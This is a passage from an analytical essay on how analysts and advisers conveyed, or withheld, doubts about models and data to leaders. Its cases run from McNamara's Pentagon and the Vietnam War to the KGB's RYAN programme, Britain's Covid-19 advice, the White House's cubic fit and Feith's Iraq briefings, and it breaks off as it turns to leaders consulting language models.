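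James Schlesinger, who worked at RAND before he became Secretary of Defense, was more worried about how organisations used analysis. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) noted that the Defense Department's structure had made systems analysis relatively easy to introduce, and doubted that it would be as easy in more political civilian programmes. He also wrote, in a passage Watts quotes, that adequate measures of merit did not yet exist for most higher-order problems and that much of any such measure would remain subjective. The next year he set out his doubts for a Senate subcommittee in a memorandum, *Uses and Abuses of Analysis* (1968).

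McKean, whose book with Hitch helped to launch McNamara's reforms, also changed his mind. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), he soon worried that the new system could lend itself to central control, the suppression of alternatives and the neglect of uncertainty.

Leading analysts therefore knew the general limits of their models well, and told officers and senators about them. It is less clear how much ordinary analysts heeded the warnings. Quade called the fallacies "common", which suggests that he kept meeting them. Twelve years later, *Beware the Pitfalls* (Majone and Quade, 1980) still warned about common errors. General warnings are also of limited use to a leader judging a particular study. An officer might finish the RAND course knowing that performance figures tend to be optimistic, and still not know whether a study's figure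 of 80% should be 75% or 50%.

### Vietnam

Enthoven's office warned about particular numbers during the Vietnam War. Its Southeast Asia analysts published regular reports on the fighting, casualties and control of the countryside. The Department of Defense (1975) later reissued these reports, which filled 2,793 pages.

American strategy depended on attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. In the spring of 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked for about 200,000 more troops. In a memorandum to McNamara on 4 May, later published in the Pentagon Papers, Enthoven wrote that on the most optimistic assumptions the extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week. That was about 400 more than the enemy could replace each week, and at that rate the war would take ten years.

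Enthoven then named the assumptions. Enemy losses would have to rise in proportion to American numbers, and the unusually favourable ratio of enemy to American deaths in early 1967 would have to continue. If the ratio returned to its 1966 average, the enemy would lose about 2,100 a week. The first calculation implied that the enemy could replace about 3,300 a week, so their army could grow by up to 1,200 a week even after the reinforcements arrived.

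The office also had evidence against the assumption that enemy losses would rise in proportion to the number of American troops. Its analysts reviewed accounts of 56 engagements from 1966 and judged that in nearly four-fifths of them the enemy had either started the fight or surprised the Americans from prepared positions. An enemy who usually chooses when to fight can reduce his losses by fighting less. The sample was small and included only engagements described in enough detail to classify, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but it would have to be far too high for the assumption to hold.

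McNamara received the official optimistic case, the assumptions behind it and the result if one of them failed, which is close to what a leader should want from an expert intermediary. The optimistic case was also an *a fortiori* argument, because even someone who accepted it had to explain why the country should fight for ten more years.

The memorandum's effect is hard to judge. President Johnson raised the troop ceiling by about 55,000 instead of 200,000, but McNamara already doubted the strategy of attrition, and sending the full number would probably have required calling up the reserves, which Johnson wanted to avoid. After the enemy's Tet offensive in early 1968, the military asked for another 206,000 troops, and Enthoven's office again supplied arguments against sending them. Johnson sent only a small fraction, but the offensive had also shaken public support for the war, and the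 cost of the request alarmed his advisers. The analysis may have helped to limit the reinforcements in both years, but it did not change the strategy in 1967.

Enthoven and Smith wrote that their office had no central part in decisions about the war, and that Washington had done too little analysis of it. As former members of the office, they had an interest in saying so, because critics blamed McNamara's analysts for the war. But Westmoreland's command did not answer to Enthoven, and the analysts had no authority over how it fought. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), Robert Komer also examined how institutions had constrained American performance. He had run the programme to secure the villages, so he too had a record to defend.

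### Counting who controlled the villages

The Hamlet Evaluation System was an attempt to measure that programme. According to the National Archives (2023), the Pentagon's analysis office created it on the Secretary of Defense's instructions. Every month, American advisers reported on security, government, and social and economic conditions in their districts' hamlets.

Such a system can show progress when little has changed. A hamlet's average score might rise because it gained a school and a clinic, even though guerrillas still collect taxes there at night. The share of the population in secure places can also grow because people have fled to the towns. Advisers who rated the hamlets were usually also working to improve them, so they were tempted to give good scores. While the system was in use, the Army paid for an outside study, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues,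 1968).

The Vietnam Special Studies Group, which advised Nixon's White House, developed a stricter measure. One of the people who worked on it wrote in Small Wars Journal that they checked the hamlet reports against other reporting and observations for the three years from January 1967. They counted people as under one side's control only if that side's security forces were strong enough to keep the other side from having any practical control over them. They classed everyone in between as contested, so the hamlet with the school and the night-time tax collectors could no longer count as the government's.

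This corrected a serious weakness, but the White House received the measure after the United States had started to withdraw troops. It could inform judgements about how fast to leave, but it came too late for the decisions to send troops between 1965 and 1967.

*The War in Numbers* reports that official weekly counts of Americans killed were quite accurate, but daily counts were seriously wrong because the office compiling them included only deaths whose reports had already reached it. Anyone who knew how the office worked could have explained this in a sentence to readers, who could not have told it from the figures.

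### The dispute over missile defence

In 1969 systems analysis became the subject of a public dispute. The Nixon administration wanted to build Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, to protect American Minuteman missiles in their silos. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's air-base study, supported it. George Rathjens, Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the scientists who opposed it.

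One disagreement was over how many undefended missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Rathjens told senators that about a quarter would survive even if the Soviet force grew as fast as the Pentagon feared. Wohlstetter put the figure at 5%. For a force of 1,000 missiles, the estimates were about 250 survivors and 50. They used different figures for the strength of the silos and for the warheads on each Soviet missile, and disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could quickly fire replacements for missiles that failed.

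The last assumption can determine whether any silos survive in the calculation. Suppose an attacker has 1,500 warheads for 1,000 silos, a fifth of the warheads fail, and every one that works destroys its silo. If the attacker has to assign them all in advance, half the silos face one warhead and half face two. About 100 silos survive in the first group and 20 in the second, or 120 in all. If the attacker can see which warheads have failed and replace them, there are 1,200 working warheads, enough to destroy every silo. A senator who heard only "120" or "none" could not know that the difference came from an assumption about Soviet launch procedures.

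In a letter of 8 November 1969, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to look into his opponents' professional conduct. The society appointed a committee and devoted the whole September 1971 issue of its journal to the result. According to *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, the issue contained eleven pages of guidelines and more than a hundred pages of appendices, some of which reproduced the conflicting Senate testimony.

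The committee harshly criticised the opponents. A column by Joseph Alsop, reprinted in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, reported that it had found Rathjens guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards", mostly for leaving out data that would have weakened his case. It had also faulted Wiesner and Weinberg for presenting calculations as if they had official standing. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) covered the 26-page reply, in which the three scientists called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of.

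There were good reasons to distrust the verdict. One side had brought the complaint, and five of the twelve members of the society's council objected to its acting as something like a court. The committee had also focused on a calculation that was not the opponents' main argument. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the opponents had conceded that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable if the Soviet Union built enough missiles. Their central objection was that Safeguard would not protect Minuteman, because the system depended on a few large, expensive radars that the Soviet Union could attack first. The Federation had opposed Safeguard, but its point does not depend on whose survival figure was right.

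The guidelines were better received than the findings. In *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, Wagner (1972) praised them and made suggestions for later versions. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective, describes the Senate debate as beneficial, partly because it was the first public debate to fully explore the technical arguments over such a decision.

The public debate exposed some of the weak assumptions that an expert intermediary is supposed to point out, because each side had a reason to look for them in the other's calculation. But neither side had much reason to disclose its own, and the debate left senators to judge between experts who accused each other of misusing the data. Wohlstetter's knowledge of how studies go wrong had made him good at finding faults in other people's. He had even helped to develop the ideas in "Ten Common Pitfalls", and Kahn and Mann described him and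 Marshall as co-authors "in a creative sense".

Officials also cited experts without reporting their doubts. When senators asked David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, which independent scientists he had consulted about Safeguard, he named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that he had met Packard by chance at an airport and that he opposed the system. The Senate let Safeguard go ahead in August 1969, when the Vice President broke a tied vote.

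### Surveys and audits of the models

Most military models never received this much attention. In 1973 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reported that the Defense Department had about 450 active models. A questionnaire on 135 of them produced data on 132, or roughly 29% of the total. The auditors concluded that many models needed improvement and reported problems with the quality and availability of their data. They reprinted the operations researchers' guidelines as an appendix.

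Shubik and Brewer (1972), in *Models, Simulations, and Games*, had surveyed the same field for the Pentagon's research agency, and described models with thin documentation and little outside review. Brewer (1974), in *Summary Report of a Survey of Models, Simulations, and Games*, counts 132 models in active use at the end of 1971, the same number as GAO. The match suggests that GAO and the two researchers drew on replies to a single survey.

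The people who replied were responsible for the models and had some reason to present them well, which makes the criticisms more credible. But a survey of this kind shows only how people built and documented their models, not how often the models gave wrong answers or whether analysts told generals about the models' faults.

In 1975 John Stockfisch, writing for RAND, called for a major shift of talent from building models to gathering evidence, including from operational tests, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). In 1980 GAO's *Models, Data, And War* estimated that the Defense Department's quantitative studies cost about $250 million a year. The auditors focused on conventional forces and stressed that a decision-maker needs to know whether a number rests on scientific fact or on "quantified judgment".

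Judgement can easily pass for fact in a combat model. Suppose a panel of officers agrees that a new tank is worth 1.3 old ones. An analyst multiplies that score by the number of tanks, adds similar scores for guns and helicopters, and reports that one division has 1.17 times the strength of another. The arithmetic is correct and the result looks like a measurement, but it depends on the panel's judgement. If the officers had agreed on 1.1, the other division might have come out ahead. Running the model repeatedly would not show whether 1.3 was correct.

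GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987) assessed three Army air defence simulations on fourteen factors, including their underlying theory, their input data and how well they matched the real world. It found that all three represented combat only to a limited extent. Three simulations are too few to represent the whole department, but unlike the questionnaire, this audit examined the models themselves.

What happened to GAO's recommendation is better evidence of whether anyone listened. GAO had recommended that the Secretary of Defense explore requiring every report of a simulation's results to come with a statement about validation, meaning tests of whether the simulation was accurate enough for its use. The statement would have given readers one of the warnings that an expert intermediary should provide. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "not implemented", noting that the department was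 revising its guidance on buying weapons.

The best-known complaint is *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), by Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. They warned that the Defense Department was becoming increasingly dependent on combat models that rested on "a base of sand", because it had done too little research on what actually happens in battle. They also thought the department did not appreciate the problem, and they sent a draft of the paper to senior officials in early 1990. The paper began as a discussion among senior scientists and analysts and relies on their experience, so it does not count bad models.

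A few years after this warning, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver returned to the subject in *Combat Modeling Issues*. They found that discussions had not converged and that people too often used the names of modelling approaches as litmus tests. The Dupuy Institute, which promotes its own historical approach to combat modelling, was still making the complaint in 2017. Three analysts replied in the journal *Phalanx* the next year, and the Institute acknowledged that they did so partly to rebut the complaint.

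*Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* argues that an unvalidated model still has proper uses for analysts who have nothing better. Such a model can help people think through a problem or support an *a fortiori* argument, even if nobody should use it to predict a battle. This is a fair answer to the critics, but it makes the intermediary more important. The output looks the same whether the analyst ran the model to explore an idea or to forecast casualties, so somebody has to tell the leader which it was.

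### How well the check worked

The evidence that analysts knew their models' limits is strong for the leading figures and weaker for everyone else. Kahn, Quade, Schlesinger and Enthoven understood the problems as well as later critics did. The survey and the audits show that the people who maintained hundreds of combat models did not routinely apply this knowledge. This complicates the certainty trough, which predicts that people so close to their models would have a producer's doubts about them. Perhaps they had doubts but did not write them down, or perhaps they rarely saw their models fail because no war or realistic test exposed the errors.

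Whether analysts reported their models' limits depended on whom they worked for. Enthoven answered to McNamara and not to the generals asking for more troops, so he could criticise their case without risking his career. An analyst in a service that wanted a new weapon could not criticise the case for it as safely. In the ABM dispute, even analysts outside the government chose what to emphasise according to the side they were on. The public record is also biased towards memoranda that someone later leaked or declassified. Analysts may have given many warnings only in meetings, and may never have given many more.

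Getting leaders to listen to the analysts was the least reliable step. Leaders used warnings most when the warnings supported something they already wanted, such as a limit on missiles or troops. The Air Force ignored Paxson's study altogether, but the study's weaknesses suggest that a leader can also be right to reject an analyst's answer. A fair test of the warnings' effect would compare similar decisions made with and without a warning, which isn't possible with a handful of cases in which the analysts, leaders and politics all differed.

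### Was McNamara's own skill enough?

McNamara knew far more about numbers than most leaders. He had taught at Harvard Business School, applied statistics to bombing operations during the Second World War, and run Ford. If a leader's own ability could replace expert analysts, his should have.

He seems to have used analysis well on nuclear forces. He could follow the calculation that compared 400 warheads with 800, and he understood that it was up to him to decide where to stop. But Enthoven's staff prepared the comparison for him, and no war ever tested it, so his success is weak evidence of how he would have managed alone.

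Vietnam was harder because the problem was in the reports that supplied the numbers. In 1965 and 1966 McNamara helped to expand the war while relying on enemy body counts and similar measures. Many of these figures came from units whose commanders gained credit for high counts. A numerate reader in Washington could have checked the arithmetic, but could not have known how many of the dead were civilians or how many a company had counted twice. McNamara needed someone who knew how the reports were made and would tell him. Systematic criticism from Enthoven's office came mostly after the main decisions to escalate.

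A defence secretary who understood an analysis could still be overruled by a president who had other reasons for his decision. When McNamara came to doubt the war, he too had trouble persuading Johnson. In May 1967 he advised against the large reinforcement and pressed for limits on the bombing. By November he was recommending that the bombing stop, and Johnson soon announced that McNamara would leave for the World Bank. Much the same had happened with missile defence. In September 1967 McNamara explained at length in a speech why a large defence against Soviet missiles would not work, then announced a smaller system against China that Johnson had decided to build.

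Like McNamara, Schlesinger was numerate when he became Secretary of Defense in 1973, but he had also spent years at RAND studying how analyses go wrong. Within a year he gave senators the secret warning about missile accuracy described earlier. His experience as an analyst may have taught him to ask where a number came from, which McNamara had not reliably learned from his training in business and statistics. One man's testimony cannot establish that, and Schlesinger's temperament may explain as much as his time at RAND.

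## How did earlier leaders fare with experts in the chain and without them?

McNamara had analysts who answered to him and could criticise the generals. Yuri Andropov, who ran the Soviet security service, the KGB, and later led the country, had far more people gathering and processing evidence for him, but few of them had much to gain by telling him he was wrong.

### Soviet officers and a model of American intentions

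In May 1981 Andropov told a KGB conference that the United States was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made the search for warning signs the KGB's top priority. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

The name RYAN covered both a worldwide hunt for information and a computer model. The main account of the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015. According to the board, the KGB began using the model in 1979. It held about 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, and some 200 employees updated it. The model fixed American power at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the model rated Soviet power at 45.

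The model therefore measured relative strength, not the chance of an attack. To infer that chance, the KGB assumed that the United States might strike if it pulled far enough ahead. No test could show whether that assumption, or the line at 40, was right. The weights given to each item mattered just as much. Suppose a country scores 35 for its economy and 55 for its armed forces. If the two count equally, the total is 45. If the economy gets three-quarters of the weight, the total drops to 40, though the country itself hasn't changed. The KGB reportedly chose the items by asking what had decided the Second World War.

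The Politburo, which governed the country, reportedly received the results every month. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this was why a model that put a number on the strategic balance appealed to them. But the board also called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear" and found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans.

The evidence is better for the officers who collected the information. Many senior KGB specialists on America had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views. None of the political officers working on RYAN in the London station believed an attack was close. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

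The station kept sending the reports. Moscow required one every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new. In March 1984, a month after Andropov died, the head of the station had an officer forward a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. It reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Moscow had also listed blood drives as a possible sign of war, so the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

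An officer could defend each of these reports, because the exercise and the blood drive were real and deciding what they meant was arguably Moscow's job. But the station usually sent its reports without context or a named source, so a reader in Moscow could not tell a newspaper story from a secret. The head of the station knew of the officers' doubts, but the reports sent to Moscow did not include them.

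Much of this comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Historians have also challenged the board's larger claim that fear of an attack peaked dangerously in November 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks (2021) cites one commentator who wrote that computer models had brought the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from the Soviet Union's former allies to argue that RYAN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986.

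Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reaches a similar conclusion from East German files and dates the first steps towards putting RYAN into operation to 1984. One of those files is *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), which Wolf, the East German spy chief, sent to a colleague that August. It records that the KGB had set up a division for RYAN only the month before. A visiting KGB general warned against being deceived by a large number of apparent signs, and said that Soviet computer projects tended to fail if their designers had not solved the basic problems first. Wolf later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

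If Miles is right, the experts' scepticism did some good, because it kept an unfinished system away from the largest decisions. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and the files of Moscow's allies are better evidence of what Moscow told them than of what the Politburo read. Neither account gives a reason to dismiss the London cables.

American leaders had their own experts in the chain. In two estimates in 1984, the US intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this was wrong, but objected even more to the agencies' certainty. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. An explanation with a one-in-five chance of being true can still deserve a president's attention if ignoring it might lead to nuclear war.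 Miles's evidence suggests that the agencies were right about Soviet fears, but it does not resolve the board's complaint about how they presented their judgement.

### Britain's advisers in the pandemic

Britain's chain in 2020 was longer and far more open. University groups ran epidemic models and compared results in a committee called SPI-M-O, which reported to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, took SAGE's conclusions to ministers. The modellers drafted the *COVID-19 reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020), a typical SPI-M-O paper, and SAGE agreed it.

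Requiring several groups to agree protects ministers from one group's mistake, but it takes time. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an Imperial College London modeller complained about the delay in agreeing on the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. The Imperial group published an estimate on 11 February 2020, but SPI-M-O did not report one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. If cases were doubling every four days, they would have grown about 27-fold in those 19 days. The modeller's own group had to wait, and nobody can show that ministers would have acted sooner on its estimate alone.

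The advisers also got the speed of the epidemic wrong. SAGE's minutes put the doubling time at five to six days on 16 March and three to four days a week later. The Imperial witness's retrospective estimate for mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days, within the range his group had explored at the time. Over two weeks, infections grow about elevenfold if they double every four days and about sixfold if they double every five and a half. A minister who planned for the slower epidemic would have faced nearly twice as many infections as expected.

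Better reporting could not have fixed this, because the advisers themselves lacked the information. *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025) gives the public inquiry's findings on how the country's four governments made their main decisions. According to the summary by Pym (2025) in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but the scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely it was spreading. Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up containment. The BBC reported that Vallance admitted the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections.

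Ministers kept saying that they were "following the science". A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) in defence of SAGE pointed out that its role was to advise decision-makers, not to tell them what to do. The inquiry found that ministers' advice lacked proper economic and social modelling, according to the prime minister's statement on its report in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025). They had projections of deaths but nothing comparable for lost schooling or closed businesses.

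Some of the correction in March came from outside the formal chain. Ben Warner, a data scientist in Downing Street who sat in on SAGE meetings, concluded that the plan would overwhelm the hospitals. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, later said Warner and other officials convinced him of this around 13 March. Cummings had his own record to defend, but the episode suggests that a leader can benefit from an analyst who reads the experts' work without belonging to their committee. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown a week later.

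Heather Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, described the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". She cited an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That figure also came from a model, and it depends on how people would have behaved if lockdown had started earlier. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), long-standing critics of lockdowns, complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the inquiry did not ask why advisers and ministers had accepted faulty assumptions so readily, which is a reasonable question.

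In September 2020, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, received advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, but did not follow it. On 20 September, he heard by video from several scientists, including Carl Heneghan, who opposed another lockdown, and John Edmunds, a SAGE member who wanted tighter restrictions. The next day, SAGE put a short lockdown first on a list of measures to consider immediately. Johnson chose milder measures, and England went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

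The same advisers could also present too alarming a picture. When Johnson announced that lockdown, Vallance and Whitty showed a chart in which one scenario reached about 4,000 deaths a day. The scenario was weeks old, and its modellers had since produced lower figures. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, criticised the government for publicly using data without publishing their sources and assumptions.

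### The White House's cubic fit

In late March 2020, the models President Trump's advisers had projected between 100,000 and 240,000 American deaths in the best case. According to a Washington Post report quoted in emptywheel's *Live and Let Die* (2020), Trump was impatient to reopen the economy and wanted data to justify it. Kevin Hassett, an economist and former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers with no background in infectious disease, then produced a separate analysis with a small team.

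On 5 May the Council posted a chart with several curves for daily deaths. One, labelled as a cubic fit, fell almost to zero by 15 May, but in mid-May well over a thousand Americans were still dying of the disease each day. StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020) noted that none of the curves looked much like the data, since they all missed the weekly cycle in death reporting. The other main projection, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, showed deaths continuing until August, and the virologist Trevor Bedford thought even that was optimistic.

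A cubic is a curve of the form *a* + *bt* + *ct*² + *dt*³, where *t* is time. Anyone with a spreadsheet can find the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit a set of points. The formula contains nothing about infection, so the curve's path beyond the last point depends only on the formula and the points it was fitted to. Suppose daily deaths average 200, 1,000, 1,900 and 2,000 in four successive weeks. The only cubic that passes through all four figures gives 400 deaths a day in the fifth week and minus 3,800 in the sixth. Fitting the logarithm of deaths avoids negative death counts, but the curve can still fall steeply towards zero for no medical reason.

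The Council had said something like this. Its post, which Balloon Juice (2020) reproduces, called the curve a "curve-fitting exercise" that helped people visualise irregular data. Yet according to a news report quoted in Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020), White House officials had been relying on the cubic model, along with IHME's, to make decisions about reopening. The caveat was in the text, but the chart showed the curve continuing ten days into the future and stopping near zero.

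The experts' model was not much of a safeguard either. According to Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020), IHME nearly doubled its own projection around the day of the Council's post, to 134,475 deaths by early August. In early April it had projected about 60,000, which the country passed before the end of that month. IHME had also begun by fitting curves to past deaths. Other epidemiologists had criticised this, and they could see what was wrong because IHME had published its method. Critics outside the White House could not examine Hassett's curve until the Council posted it, and then they identified the problem within hours. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reported two days later that the curve came from a basic Excel function.

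The curve's effect is hard to judge. Trump had already published guidelines for reopening on 16 April and left the timing largely to state governors. He might have pressed them to reopen even without the curve.

### The Pentagon's own reading of Iraq intelligence

The raw evidence in the Iraq case consisted of reports, some second-hand, from informants, prisoners and foreign governments, rather than a model's output. The comparison is still useful because intelligence analysts judge how far to trust such reports, much as epidemiologists judge how far to trust a projection.

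In 2002 a few officials under Douglas Feith, the undersecretary of defense for policy, searched these reports for links between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaida. In August they briefed Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and a week later George Tenet, the director of the CIA. They briefed senior White House staff in September. They described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaida. The intelligence agencies accepted that there had been contacts but did not think the evidence supported a relationship that close.

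The officials changed the briefing for different audiences. They showed Rumsfeld and the White House a slide criticising how the agencies assessed the evidence, but left it out for Tenet, who was best placed to answer it. The White House version also included an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi officer and the leader of the September 11 hijackers, which the agencies doubted had happened. Tenet later told senators that he had not known about the White House briefing.

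The Defense Department's Inspector General reviewed the policy office's work in 2007. The department's own summary, *IG Report* (2007), stresses the finding that the office had acted legally and with authority. But the Inspector General also judged some of the work inappropriate, because the officials had produced what amounted to intelligence assessments without clearly showing where they differed from the agencies' consensus. Gary Thomas of Voice of America reported that the Inspector General also found Feith's office was predisposed to look for a link.

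Feith told Fox News that it was "bizarre" to call the work inappropriate but not unauthorised. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (2007) quoted a congressional committee's finding that policymakers' probing questions "actually improved" the CIA's work. That is a good reason to let leaders and their staff question analysts, but it does not justify a briefing that leaves out what the analysts would have replied. Eric Edelman, Feith's successor, argued in a rebuttal covered by The Washington Times (2007) that Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had directed the work, which would mean that the leaders themselves had asked to bypass the analysts.

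The analysts themselves were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented on whether Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. The public version of the estimate left out much of the hedging. If White House officials had ignored Feith's staff and listened only to the agencies, they would have been better informed about al-Qaida but still wrong about the weapons.

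### A control room without keyboards

Some designers have deliberately removed intermediaries for reasons unrelated to wanting a particular answer. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes Project Cybersyn, through which Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile hoped to manage the industries it had nationalised. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, began work on it with a Chilean team in 1971. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a program called Cyberstride checked them for unusual changes. Officials would then discuss the results in an operations room with seven swivel chairs, using large buttons in the armrests to control the displays.

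The chairs had no keyboards because Beer expected that senior officials who could not type would bring in a secretary to do it, and he wanted nobody between the officials and the machine. But other people still did much of the work out of the officials' sight. Designers drew many of the charts by hand and photographed them as slides. An official who pressed a button would see a graph chosen and prepared by several people, none of whom would be in the room to answer questions.

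Cyberstride made better use of local knowledge. When it detected a problem, it was supposed to warn the factory first, and more senior officials only if the factory did not solve the problem in time. A manager who knew that output had dropped because of a planned repair could therefore explain it before a minister saw the figure. The project also included a simulation of the whole economy, but Beer later recalled that nobody was keen to rely on its results.

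The operations room never became a working centre of government. Allende visited it at the end of 1972, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. The telex network did prove useful. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used it to find out which roads were open and where they could get trucks and supplies. But they were exchanging messages with people on the spot, so this is very little evidence of how far leaders would have trusted a model they used by themselves.

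### Executives and their chauffeurs

American companies tried direct access on a larger scale. Executive information systems put a firm's sales, costs and forecasts on a screen for its top managers. *The CEO Goes On-Line* (1982), by John Rockart and Michael Treacy, described about sixteen companies in which at least one of the three most senior people regularly used a computer personally. Some of these executives mostly called up standard reports, while others did their own analysis. George Hatsopoulos of Thermo Electron, an engineer, wrote programs himself.

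Ben Heineman, who ran the conglomerate Northwest Industries, said that working through the data himself helped him ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. This is the best case for direct access. An executive who spends an evening comparing a division's forecasts with its results may learn that the forecasts are always too optimistic, which a subordinate might hesitate to say. But Heineman was asking about a business he had run for years, so he could compare the figures with what he already knew.

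Many managers did not operate these systems themselves. Peter Keen's *Interactive Computer Systems for Managers* (1976) had already discussed the intermediaries who did it for them, known in the field as "chauffeurs". A chauffeur who only typed what the manager asked for did nothing to keep the manager from trusting the system too much. One who knew the data might do part of an analyst's job, for example by mentioning that last year's sales included a subsidiary the firm had since sold. Even executives who used the computer themselves relied on support staff, some of whom coached them.

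Lockheed-Georgia, an aircraft manufacturer, kept experts available to the executives who used its information system, which George Houdeshel and Hugh Watson described in *MIS Quarterly* in 1987. Analysts prepared the screens and added comments to explain the figures. Each screen also gave the source of the information and the name and telephone number of someone who could answer questions about it, so executives could read the figures on their own and still know whom to call if one looked odd.

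The evidence on what managers gained is thin. In 1993, Dorothy Leidner and Joyce Elam reported on a survey of executives who used these systems. Those who used them more often and for longer said they identified problems and made decisions faster, and did more analysis. The executives were describing their own habits, and people who like analysis may use such systems more. The survey did not measure whether their decisions were better. Rockart and Treacy looked for companies whose leaders already used computers, so their cases cannot show what would happen to a typical chief executive. John Dearden of Harvard Business School replied to such claims in 1983, and doubted that computers would change the job of top management much.

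### What the leaders already wanted

The Soviet, British and American government cases are easier to compare if the leader's own inclination is set beside the doubts.

| Case | Who had doubts | Where the doubts stopped | What the leader already believed or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RYAN | KGB specialists and officers in London | With the head of the London station | Andropov believed that the United States was preparing for war |
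| Britain, March 2020 | Some modellers, then officials in Downing Street | In committees waiting for agreement, though many advisers had no such doubts | Ministers showed little urgency |
| Britain, September 2020 | SAGE, about milder measures | They reached Johnson, who overruled them | Johnson was reluctant to lock down again |
| Cubic fit | Epidemiologists | Outside Hassett's team until the chart became public | Trump wanted to reopen the economy |
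| Iraq and al-Qaida | CIA and other intelligence analysts | Feith's staff left them off the slides | Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had directed the work |

In both cases where officials bypassed the experts, someone senior wanted a different answer from the one the experts gave. Bypassing them may therefore have been more a result of over-trust in a favoured conclusion than a cause of it. Trump and Rumsfeld would have wanted the same things even if Hassett had never opened a spreadsheet or Feith's staff had sent their slides to the CIA for correction. Andropov also had a strong prior belief, and his experts reinforced it.

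These cases became famous because something went wrong, or seemed to. Inquiries rarely follow when a leader skips the experts and turns out to be right, or when an advisory committee talks a minister out of a bad idea. Counting the known failures with and without experts would therefore not show which arrangement fails more often.

The cases are more useful for showing how an intermediary can help or harm. The doubters in the London station could have helped Soviet leaders only by passing on their doubts. Instead, officers took an ordinary newspaper story, removed its source and gave it the highest priority, so it carried more authority in Moscow than it had in the newspaper. A Soviet leader who read the newspaper would have been less misled than one who relied on the cable. In March 2020, by contrast, British ministers needed better data on infections, and adding or removing an adviser would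 not have supplied it.

Experts corrected themselves fairly quickly when they had fresh evidence and were free to change their minds. SAGE cut its estimate of the doubling time within a week, and IHME revised its projection after a month of criticism. RYAN lost importance more slowly. By early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously, but by then more than two years had passed without the expected attack, and Andropov and his defence minister, two of the men who had feared it most, were dead.

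## Are leaders now putting questions to language models themselves?

Trump got his cubic fit from Hassett, and Rumsfeld got his account of Iraq and al-Qaida from Feith's staff. Both men needed other people to produce an alternative to the experts' answer, but a leader can now get one directly from a language model.

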